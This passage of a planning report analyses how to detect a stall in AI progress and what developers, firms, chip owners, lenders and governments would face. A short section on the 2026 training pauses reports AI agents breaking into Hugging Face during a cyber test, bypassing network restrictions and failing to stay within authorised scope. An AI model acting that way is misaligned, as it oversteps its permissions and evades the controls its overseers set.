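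Scenarios are more useful for tracing consequences. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but Open Frontier has far more layoffs and cyberattacks because businesses give AI more autonomy and anyone can run capable models. A slowdown alone would therefore not protect jobs or computer networks. The office assumed these differences rather than measuring them, but a planner can still check whether a policy would work in both scenarios.

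Departments don't always make that check. In the office's only worked example, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would be highly capable, so it left out both slowdown scenarios and tested its policies against the other three. The exercise therefore could not show which policies would fail if AI improved more slowly than expected.

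## How to recognise a stall and identify its cause

A stall lasts several years by definition, so nobody can confirm one in its first months. Planners need earlier signs, but common measures of AI capability can level off while models are still improving.

### Why a stall is hard to see

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so even much better successors can gain at most two percentage points there. Judged by that benchmark alone, continued progress would look like a stall.

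METR's time horizons ran into the same problem, because METR had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite took a person eight hours or longer. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of recent months might be real or a statistical artefact. Choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

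METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The earlier 16-hour ceiling had been a limit of the tests. At that doubling rate, even raising a test suite's ceiling fourfold would keep it useful for only about seven more months.

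METR is also trying a measure without a maximum score, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

Progress can stop in one kind of work and continue in another. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. Naam estimates that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, who were also unrepresentative. These criticisms give reason to doubt the measured lengths of the horizons, but a constant error would not hide a stall.

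Public scores can stay flat while capability rises, because developers sometimes withhold their best models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, which was about as good at cyberattacks. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-5.5 too, public scores would not have shown the improvement.

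Releases also bunch together, with quiet weeks in between. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, so a delay at OpenAI alone could look like a stall across the field.

### How long a wait for a record would be unusual

The ECI is better suited to detecting a stall than any single test because it can keep rising when some of its nearly 40 benchmarks reach their maximum. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with the best score rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских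 задач* (2026).

The 13 records came 53 days apart on average. The shortest wait was 16 days, and the longest was 104, from December 2024 to March 2025. If records arrived at random at this average rate, the chance of waiting more than t days would be

P = e^(−t/53)

| Wait without a record | Chance for any one wait | Chance of at least one such wait in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% | 93% |
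| 5 months | 6% | 55% |
| 8 months | 1% | 13% |
| 12 months | 0.1% | 1% |

Actual waits have varied less than this formula implies, so long waits are probably rarer than the table suggests. Five months without a record would be a good reason to look for a cause, and eight months would be strong evidence that the pace since 2024 had ended.

Eight months without a new record would not prove a stall. GPT-4 set a record in March 2023 that no model beat for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by a third of a point, and over the following year the record rose 16 points.

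Planners who track only the time between records can also miss a slowdown, because some records are tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. Planners should also check the gain over a whole year. If the growth rate halved from 14 points a year to 7, the record would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months, barely more than the margin of error on a recent top score, which is about three points either way. After a year it would be 7 points below.

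Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale guarantees that one extra point always represents the same improvement. A halved growth rate on the ECI therefore need not mean that capability is growing half as fast. The time since the last record is less affected by this problem, because it depends only on whether one model is better than another.

### Plateaus announced too early

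In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025 just after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt (2025) noted that the year had brought no very large jumps. He had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by then. His own figures still showed horizons doubling every 135 days, and he did not claim that progress had stopped. The record ECI score then rose only 3.2 points in the six months to mid-October, less than half the average rate, which gave more reason for doubt. But it rose 8.3 points in the next six months, and METR's record time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026.

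The plateau that Dettmers suspected in Google's Gemini did not last either. Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1 in November 2025, and by June 2026 the record had risen to 162.5.

Judgements about whether AI progress has stalled often fail because one method slows down just as another takes over. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored five points lower than the company's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier. An observer who followed only models like GPT-4.5 would have seen slow progress and missed the faster progress in reasoning models.

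*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November results showed no slowdown yet, but the prediction is still open.

### Signs that separate the causes

Planners can't identify the cause of a slowdown from prices alone and have to look at the growth of compute too. In 2026, for example, chip rents and memory prices rose sharply while the supply of compute was growing fast.

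| Cause | Growth of compute | Price of compute | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit | Slows | Rises | Each dollar stops buying more computing power; suppliers stay sold out |
| Fall in demand or capital | Slows | Falls | Buyers cancel orders; waiting times shorten |
| Diminishing returns | Continues at first | Changes little at first | Larger training runs bring smaller gains |
| Deliberate pause | Continues | Changes little | Trained models stay unreleased |

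A loss of capital can look like a hardware limit for a time. If lenders withdraw while users still want more AI, companies order fewer chips, but the rent for existing ones stays high. The difference shows in chip and memory makers' orders, which exceed what they can supply under a hardware limit but shrink if lenders withdraw. Orders exceeded supply in 2026, when the chairman of SK hynix's parent group expected memory demand to stay about 20 per cent above supply, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

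A memory shortage could also make models run more slowly before it slowed the growth of total computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in March 2026 that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips (the speed at which they can read their memory) was growing 4.1-fold a year.

Detecting diminishing returns requires an estimate of how much extra compute should improve AI performance. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in training compute should add about 10 points a year, even without better algorithms. If training compute kept growing at that pace and the record ECI score rose only three points in a year, returns would have fallen well below their past level. Outsiders can make this comparison only roughly without disclosed compute figures.

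OpenAI has proposed a more direct measure, the perplexity of a model after the first phase of training. In November it published this figure for its own models and asked other developers to do the same, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity equals e raised to the loss, which scaling laws predict, so it would show whether extra compute still brought the expected gain. Like the scaling laws, it leaves out the effects of later training, and companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text.

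A newly made processor takes about a year to contribute to a released model, so planners should compare today's scores with compute from a year ago. A hardware limit would usually appear in supply figures long before it appeared in the ECI.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 for reasons other than hardware. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

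In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

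The signs fit a deliberate pause. OpenAI had a trained model that it did not release, and the world's compute kept growing. The company also moved people to other work, and it reports that documented working time on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September. The effect on public capability was small, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after its predecessor's planned release.

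A longer pause would be harder to interpret. A company short of chips might also hold back a finished model because it was too expensive to run, and could give safety as the reason. Outsiders would need to know what the company had trained and why it was waiting. Anthropic says it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But that access, and what METR may publish, still depend on company policy.

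### Indicators to watch

The thresholds in the last column are rules of thumb based on the rates above. A single reading can be noise, so planners should check that at least one measure of capability and one of supply or spending agree before concluding that compute is limiting AI progress.

| Indicator | Latest value | Source | Publication delay | Reading that would change a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
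| Best ECI score | Rising 14 points a year | Epoch AI | A few weeks | No record for five months, or less than 7 points gained in a year |
| Time horizon | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Faisal, on METR's results | At least one to two weeks after testing begins, sometimes months | Doubling takes over eight months, with enough harder tasks left |
| Agents' success on real two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% in October 2026 | OpenAI | About a month, no fixed schedule | No improvement for six months |
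| New computing capacity | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI | About three months | Growth below 1.5-fold for two quarters |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips | Growing 4.1-fold a year in March 2026 | Epoch AI | Months | Growth falls by half while memory prices rise |
| Price of a 16-gigabit memory chip | $48 in September 2026 | TechRadar | Weeks | A sharp fall while growth in new capacity also slows |
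| Hyperscaler spending forecast for 2027 | About $1.1 trillion | Vanguard | Up to three months | Cuts in two successive quarters |
| Perplexity after the first phase of training | OpenAI published its record in November 2026 | thezvi | No fixed schedule | Gains fall below what the added compute predicts |
| Unreleased models | No regular public figures | METR staff at Anthropic | Months, with parts removed | Evaluators report much better models held back for six months |

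## What companies and research organisations would need to plan for

The cause of a stall would matter to organisations as much as its length. A chip shortage would make compute expensive and its owners richer, while a loss of investment or demand would make compute cheap and leave its owners struggling to repay their loans. A plan that covers only one of these cases could fail badly in the other.

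### AI developers

A developer with fixed compute can give more to one use only by taking it from another. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

Developers could enlarge their final training runs fairly easily. If these runs take a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a developer can double their compute by cutting other research compute by a ninth. That other compute goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that developers never release, according to Denain and Wu. Dividing compute between experiments and customers would be harder. Serving customers brings in revenue now, but experiments may show how to serve more of them with the same chips.

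Efficiency gains can ease that choice. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had raised the throughput of its Copilot assistants by more than 50 per cent in one quarter, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. Suppose a developer splits 100 units of compute equally between research and serving users. After a 50 per cent gain in throughput, it could serve the same users with 33 units and move the other 17 to research, increasing research compute by a third.

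Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can also get the same performance by training a model more or by using more compute for each answer. In an illustrative case, doubling the training compute halves the compute per answer. A model that takes 40 units to train and 40 a year to serve needs 200 units over four years. With twice the training, it takes 80 units to train and 20 a year to serve, for a total of 160. If the developer replaces the model after one year, the extra training instead raises the total from 80 units to 100. In a stall, models would stay in use for longer, so developers would have more reason to reduce the compute each one needs per answer.

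A stall would also change how AI companies compete. Epoch AI has argued that companies can't keep a market advantage for long with a fixed level of capability, because open models that run on a personal computer soon catch up. They have to keep improving their models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software. A stall would largely remove the first option. If chips were scarce, a developer whose model needed half as much compute per answer could serve twice as many customers. If demand had collapsed, developers with spare chips would probably cut prices.

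Developers also have to order compute long before they know how much they can sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his approach on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve. If the company ordered compute for tenfold growth and got fivefold, it would have half the revenue it had planned for and could go bankrupt. Amodei therefore buys less compute than the trend suggests and accepts that Anthropic may not meet all demand. This caution may have contributed to the company's rationing in 2026, but it would limit losses in a stall.

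A developer that has bought too much compute can rent some of it out, but only while other companies are short of it. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

### Firms that use AI

The most fragile plans assume that a future model will fix today's failures. For example, an insurer's AI system might correctly settle 80 of every 100 simple claims, when the insurer needs 95 before it can close a claims office. The insurer expects each year's models to halve the failures, from 20 to 10 after one year and to 5 after two. If models stopped improving, it would still need staff for 20 of every 100 claims, and it would be in serious difficulty if it had already let them go.

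An organisation could try to improve reliability with more compute. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 tasks. If software could detect the 20 failures and a second attempt succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the total would rise to 96, for 20 per cent more compute. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same model often fails repeatedly on the same cases and many failures are hard to detect automatically. If a shortage had caused the stall, the extra compute would also be expensive or unavailable.

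Cloud providers may not put outside customers first. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft did not have enough AI capacity to meet demand from both their customers and their own services, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). A provider that sells its own AI products has to decide whether to use its chips for those products or rent them to other firms.

Firms that don't need the newest chips can avoid much of a price rise. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The price of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the price of older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changed. Even so, a firm would benefit from knowing which of its tasks would run acceptably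 on an older chip or a smaller model.

Companies and research organisations can apply the earlier test of the hospital's contract to their own projects, for instance by assuming that the model never improves and its price doubles. A project that fails the test may still be worth pursuing in stages, provided each stage pays for itself before the next begins.

### A capacity contract or the spot market

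Firms that run their own models can rent chips for a few hours or for several years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides the market into rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and contracts of four or five years, with AI developers dominating the last group. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in the market it describes.

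Longer contracts often have lower prices. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*, an H200 available almost immediately in China in October 2026 cost about 14 per cent more to lease than one on a five-year contract, although the two offers were not strictly comparable.

A firm that needs 100 GPUs running all year, or 876,000 GPU-hours, can sign a three-year contract at $2.40 an hour or buy on the spot market, now at $2.75. It could also put 60 GPUs on contract and buy the rest as needed. All the figures are illustrative. The spot prices are for the work that one of today's GPUs does in an hour, so they fall when better chips appear.

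| Future | Spot price in each year | Spot only | Contract only | 60 on contract, 40 on spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | $2.75, $2.04, $1.51 | $5.5 million | $6.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Slowdown | $2.75, $2.48, $2.23 | $6.5 million | $6.3 million | $6.4 million |
| Supply shock after one year | $2.75, $5.50, $5.50 | $12.0 million | $6.3 million | $8.6 million |

In a slowdown, the choice makes little difference to cost. Compared with buying on the spot market, the contract costs $0.8 million more under continued growth and saves $5.7 million in a supply shock. If the firm considers only those two futures, the contract is cheaper on average when the chance of a shock within the three years is above about 12 per cent.

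The contract is worth less if the provider might not honour it. Gartner, a research company, expects over 80 per cent of neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, to stop operating independently by 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner προειδοποιεί για χάσμα μεταξύ επενδύσεων και εσόδων στις υποδομές AI* (2026). If the provider had a 30 per cent chance of failing in a shock and the firm then had to pay spot prices, the threshold would rise to about 16 per cent, and higher still if the firm lost money it had paid in advance. A contract for chips already running in a data centre is safer than one for chips that a factory has yet to make.

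The table leaves out the risk that a firm can't get chips on the spot market even if it has budgeted for a higher price. SemiAnalysis found that providers seldom change their posted short-term prices, so the first sign of a shortage may be a lack of available chips. By March 2026, short-term capacity had sold out for every type of GPU.

The mixed option suits a firm whose work is only partly urgent. If a shock came, the firm could stop using the 40 spot GPUs after the first year. This would cut its total cost to $4.7 million and keep the essential work running. The right to sublet would make any contract safer, since the firm could recover some of the cost if its needs fell. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up rented clusters and subletting them.

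### Chip owners, builders and lenders

An owner's costs depend heavily on how long a chip remains worth using, because depreciation spreads the purchase price over that time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cost of an H100 bought in 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. He assumes that customers use the chip for 6,132 hours a year, or 70 per cent of the time, and that it costs $0.40 an hour to run.

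| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $13,333 | $6,667 |
| Depreciation per hour of use | $2.17 | $1.09 |
| Running cost per hour | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Rent needed to break even, before interest | $2.57 | $1.49 |

One-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that rent, a chip would lose money over a three-year life but make a profit over six years. A year later, customers were paying $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. Estimates based on advertised prices can therefore make an investment look much better than it is. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) used advertised prices to calculate that a new AI data centre could pay for itself in about a year, with a wide margin of error. At $2.74 an hour,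 the chip in the table would take nearly three years to pay for itself.

Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that depreciating a chip over more years raises reported profit even though nothing real has changed. The owner benefits only if customers still want the chip in its later years.

Most chips last for years. Zeoli cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36 per cent of its A100s and 0.82 per cent of its H100s a year, though these rates are based on only six replacements. GPUs in the French public supercomputer Jean Zay run intensively for five or six years and then more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

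Old chips lose value mainly because new ones are better. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that the second-hand price of an A100, a GPU released in 2020, had fallen by 84 per cent by March 2026. The V100, released two years earlier, had lost more than 99 per cent and sold for $60. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. He argues that companies with limited electricity have to replace working chips to get more computing from each watt (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). If new chips stopped improving, companies would no longer have that reason to replace working ones.

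In January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions. Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). A hardware stall would remove Amazon's reason for the shorter life and support Meta's choice, provided demand held up.

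The next table uses the same $40,000 chip with an initial rent of $2.75. In the first case, better chips reduce its rent by 26 per cent a year. In the other two cases, new chips are no better than old ones, so the rent depends only on demand. The last two columns show the cash left after running costs but before interest.

| Case | Rent | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | Falls 26 per cent a year | $31,200 | $39,600 |
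| Chips stop improving, demand holds | Stays at $2.75 | $43,200 | $86,500 |
| Chips stop improving, demand falls | Halves to $1.38 at once | $17,900 | $35,900 |

The owner does very well in the second case but fails to recover the purchase price in the third. A longer service life can offset some lost demand, but not a halving of rents.

Debt makes the third case worse. Zeoli reports that borrowers usually repay GPU loans over three to five years. Suppose the owner has borrowed $28,000 over four years. Repayments are $7,000 a year before interest, but the chip brings in only about $6,000. The owner would default even though, over six years, the chip would earn more than $28,000. A lender could recover more by extending the loan to six years than by seizing the chip and selling it in a weak market. The extension would be a mistake if chips were still improving, because the rent would keep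 falling.

Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by 2030 to cover their planned investment and financing and earn a 12 per cent return, but it expects AI use to bring in at most $3.6 trillion. The forecast assumes that companies keep investing at the planned pace, which they couldn't do if they couldn't get the chips. Gartner also doubts that most firms renting out compute can recover their investment before new chips replace the current ones. A hardware stall would give them more time, but a fall in demand would widen the revenue gap.

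Data-centre builders earn little from a building without chips, but they still have to pay interest on their loans. Epoch AI identified about $15.2 billion of loans for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity for Anthropic, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. At an illustrative rate of 7 per cent, interest would cost about $740 million a year for each gigawatt of empty buildings. Google has agreed to support the loans under certain conditions if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying. Builders without such a backer would need enough cash to survive a delay in chip deliveries. The buildings lose value slowly, and Microsoft now expects its data centres to last 25 years instead of 15.

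### Safety and other research groups

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how people can control them. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so findings about one model may not apply to the next. In a stall, a good method for monitoring AI agents could remain useful for years. Outside researchers could also study models closer to the frontier if open-weight developers had enough chips to catch up.

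But research groups would still need compute. A group with $500,000 to spend on one-year H100 contracts could have bought about 294,000 GPU-hours in October 2025 but only 213,000 in March 2026, when the price had risen to $2.35 per GPU-hour. As The Rundown AI points out, smaller organisations have to pay not only for a model but also for repeated runs and for people to supervise the agents.

Cheap second-hand chips can help research groups, at least for now. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a 70-billion-parameter language model on V100s that cost $60 each. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs at least nine of these 16-gigabyte chips, which would cost $540 before servers and electricity. The chips are cheap because large companies keep replacing them with better ones. In a hardware stall, those companies would keep their old chips, so research groups that rely on second-hand equipment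 might have to buy it before a stall begins.

If a loss of investment caused the stall, compute would be cheap, but donors with wealth in AI shares would have less to give. Other funders might decide that AI had become less urgent. Safety groups that justify their work only by the speed of AI progress would be especially likely to lose funding, even though existing models would still be in use and could cause harm.

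Safety teams inside AI companies would have to compete with paying customers for chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors, according to The Rundown AI, though the figure varies widely between tasks. A company that monitored all its inference at that rate would use 10 of every 60 units of compute for monitoring. It could serve 20 per cent more users by turning the monitoring off, which would be a strong temptation during a shortage. Companies could set a minimum share of compute for safety work before a shortage, when they can more easily spare it.

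### What to do now and what to leave until later

Some preparations are worthwhile whether AI progress continues or stops. Others are expensive if progress continues, so organisations should wait for a sign that it has slowed. Where possible, the table takes these signs from the list of indicators above.

| Organisation | Worth doing in any future | Wait for this sign | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Reduce the compute needed per answer; stagger the end dates of leases | New computing capacity grows less than 1.5-fold a year for two quarters | Train models for a longer period of use |
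| Firm using AI | Require each project to work with today's model; keep a second supplier | No ECI record for five months, and slower growth in computing capacity | Stop projects that need a better model |
| Chip owner or lender | Make customer contracts last at least as long as the loan | Each dollar stops buying more computing power, while rents hold | Plan for longer chip lives and consider longer loans |
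| Chip owner or lender | Keep cash for late deliveries | Spending forecasts fall for two quarters | Delay new orders |
| Research group | Get access to models and compute in writing; develop methods that work on many models | Capacity growth slows while rents rise | Buy second-hand chips or reserve capacity |

Waiting for signs of a gradual stall makes sense, because an organisation loses little by acting a few months late. A supply shock leaves no time to wait. During an ordinary shortage in spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. An organisation that couldn't manage without compute for several months has to arrange its supply before any sign of a shock appears.

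## What governments would need to plan for

A stall would also affect the pensions, electricity bills and jobs of people who own no chips and buy no AI services. Governments would have to limit that damage while the AI models already in use remained as dangerous as before.

### Financial stability

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) considered three possible outcomes of the AI boom in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes them. In the best case, AI raises productivity and inflation stays low. In a shortage, AI works as hoped, but makers of chips and other equipment can't meet demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers for a time, but the productivity gains eventually arrive. In a bust, AI or its profits fall short of expectations, and American investment, Asian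 exports and share prices all fall. The IMF does not say which outcome is most likely.

The bust would leave world GDP 1.1 per cent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 per cent lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). At the world economy's present size, the global loss is more than $1 trillion a year. 凤凰网 puts the loss at up to 1.3 percentage points of growth in 2028, which measures one year's growth rather than the total shortfall. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) gives only 0.4 per cent of GDP, perhaps because that figure covers lower investment without the full fall in share prices. The IMF's milder scenario of a year earlier assumed a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit, and cut global growth by 0.4 per cent, according to its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid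 Tech Driven Boom* (2026).

The IMF's deputy research director, Petya Koeva Brooks, thought even the newer scenario was unlikely to bring a global recession. The IMF forecasts global growth of 3.4 per cent for 2027. If a bust took 1.3 points off a similar rate in 2028, the world economy would still grow 2.1 per cent. Countries that export AI hardware, such as South Korea, would probably suffer more. South Korea's exports were over 80 per cent higher in September 2026 than a year before.

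A shortage and a bust call for opposite policies. Central banks would normally cut interest rates in a bust to support spending, but in a shortage they might have to raise them to control inflation. A government therefore needs to know why AI progress has slowed before choosing a response.

A bust could also happen without a stall. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than people expected, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If developers learned to get the same results from fewer chips, models could keep improving while chip owners and their lenders lost money.

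Losses could spread quickly because AI companies finance one another. A cloud company might buy shares in an AI developer, which promises in return to rent the cloud company's data centres. A lender then pays for the data centres, relying on that promise. If the developer's sales disappoint, its shares lose value, it can't pay the rent, and the lender may not get its money back. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. If a tenth of that revenue never came, the shortfall would be $140 billion, nearly half of the equity.

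In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were financing the AI boom mainly with equity, so a correction need not spread through the financial system. Realtid's *IMF* contrasts this with the IMF's warnings a year later. Morgan Stanley estimated that AI-related debt issuance had reached about $450 billion by September 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns*.

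Investors also borrow to buy AI shares. Suppose a fund buys $300 million of shares with $100 million of its own money and $200 million of debt. If the shares fall 20 per cent, the fund loses $60 million and has $40 million of its own money left. It then has to sell half of its remaining shares to return to its earlier ratio of debt to its own money, which pushes prices down further. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell after losses on AI shares it had bought with borrowed money, according to Realtid. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, found that such selling made July's fall in AI shares worse but did not affect core markets. In September it warned that a sharper fall was possible, according to *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns* in The Straits Times.

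Most banks would probably cope. The IMF tested them against an AI slowdown combined with trouble in bond markets, and found that banks with 22 per cent of the world's bank assets would end up with weak capital, compared with 18 per cent in its 2025 test. The test can't show how much of that weakness the AI slowdown alone would cause.

In October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to others. A useful test would include both a bust, in which chips lose value, and a shortage, in which interest rates and chip prices rise.

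Public finances are also at risk. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. Suppose a government collects 40 per cent of GDP in tax and expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth each year. If AI adds nothing, after five years GDP will be about 2.5 per cent below plan and annual tax revenue will be about 1 per cent of GDP below plan. The Bank of England warned in September that lower hopes for AI productivity could hurt government bonds as well as AI shares. Finance ministries can prepare by publishing a forecast that leaves out the gains from future models.

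### Unused power plants and lines

A utility usually pays for a power plant or transmission line up front and recovers the money from its customers over decades. If it builds for a data centre that never opens, other customers, shareholders or taxpayers have to cover the cost.

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a power plant and lines for one data centre and needs $200 million a year to recover the cost. The data centre then gets only half the planned chips and uses half the planned power.

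| Arrangement | Data centre pays per year | Others pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only for the power it uses | $100 million | $100 million |
| It pays for at least 85 per cent of the power it ordered | $170 million | $30 million |
| Same minimum, but its owner goes bankrupt | Nothing after its deposit runs out | $200 million |

If a million households shared a cost of $100 million a year, each would pay an extra $100 a year. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

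A minimum payment works well in a chip shortage, when chips are late but AI companies still earn money. It works badly in a bust because the companies that owe it may fail. Regulators can ask for large deposits or a guarantee from a richer company, though this favours the biggest developers. AI companies can also build their own power plants, which leaves the risk with them and their lenders.

Some kinds of stall could increase the demand for electricity. Chips have been getting about 29 per cent more efficient each year. If the world's AI compute grew 50 per cent a year, that improvement would limit the growth in electricity use to about 16 per cent a year. But if chips stopped getting more efficient and factories made enough of them to keep compute growing at the same rate, electricity use would also grow 50 per cent a year. A government that cancelled power projects because AI progress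 had slowed could cause a shortage.

Transmission lines take so long to build that planners can't wait to see whether a stall comes, but planners can prioritise lines that would also serve towns and factories. Gas and solar plants are much quicker to build, so a utility can wait to build them until a data centre has firm orders for chips.

### Laws based on training compute

Some AI laws impose extra duties when training compute passes a threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much compute it will use, so regulators can identify large models early and exempt small ones from the extra duties.

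Better methods weaken the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used less training compute than the EU threshold and GPT-4 used more, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4 scores 126. GPT-5 scores 150 but is below California's threshold, though the estimate of its training compute is speculative. Neither threshold counts the compute that a finished model uses to reason before it answers.

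Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. (Notable models include those that are highly cited or among the best of their time.)

| Path of investment | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off after current projects | $30 billion | 61 |
| Follows the past trend | $200 billion | 235 |
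| Booms | $1 trillion | 528 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises even if investment levels off, because developers keep training new ones. The lowest investment path already looks too low, since OpenAI's Abilene cluster was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. Regulators would still have fewer models to supervise in a stall than under continued growth, but more of the capable models could fall below the threshold.

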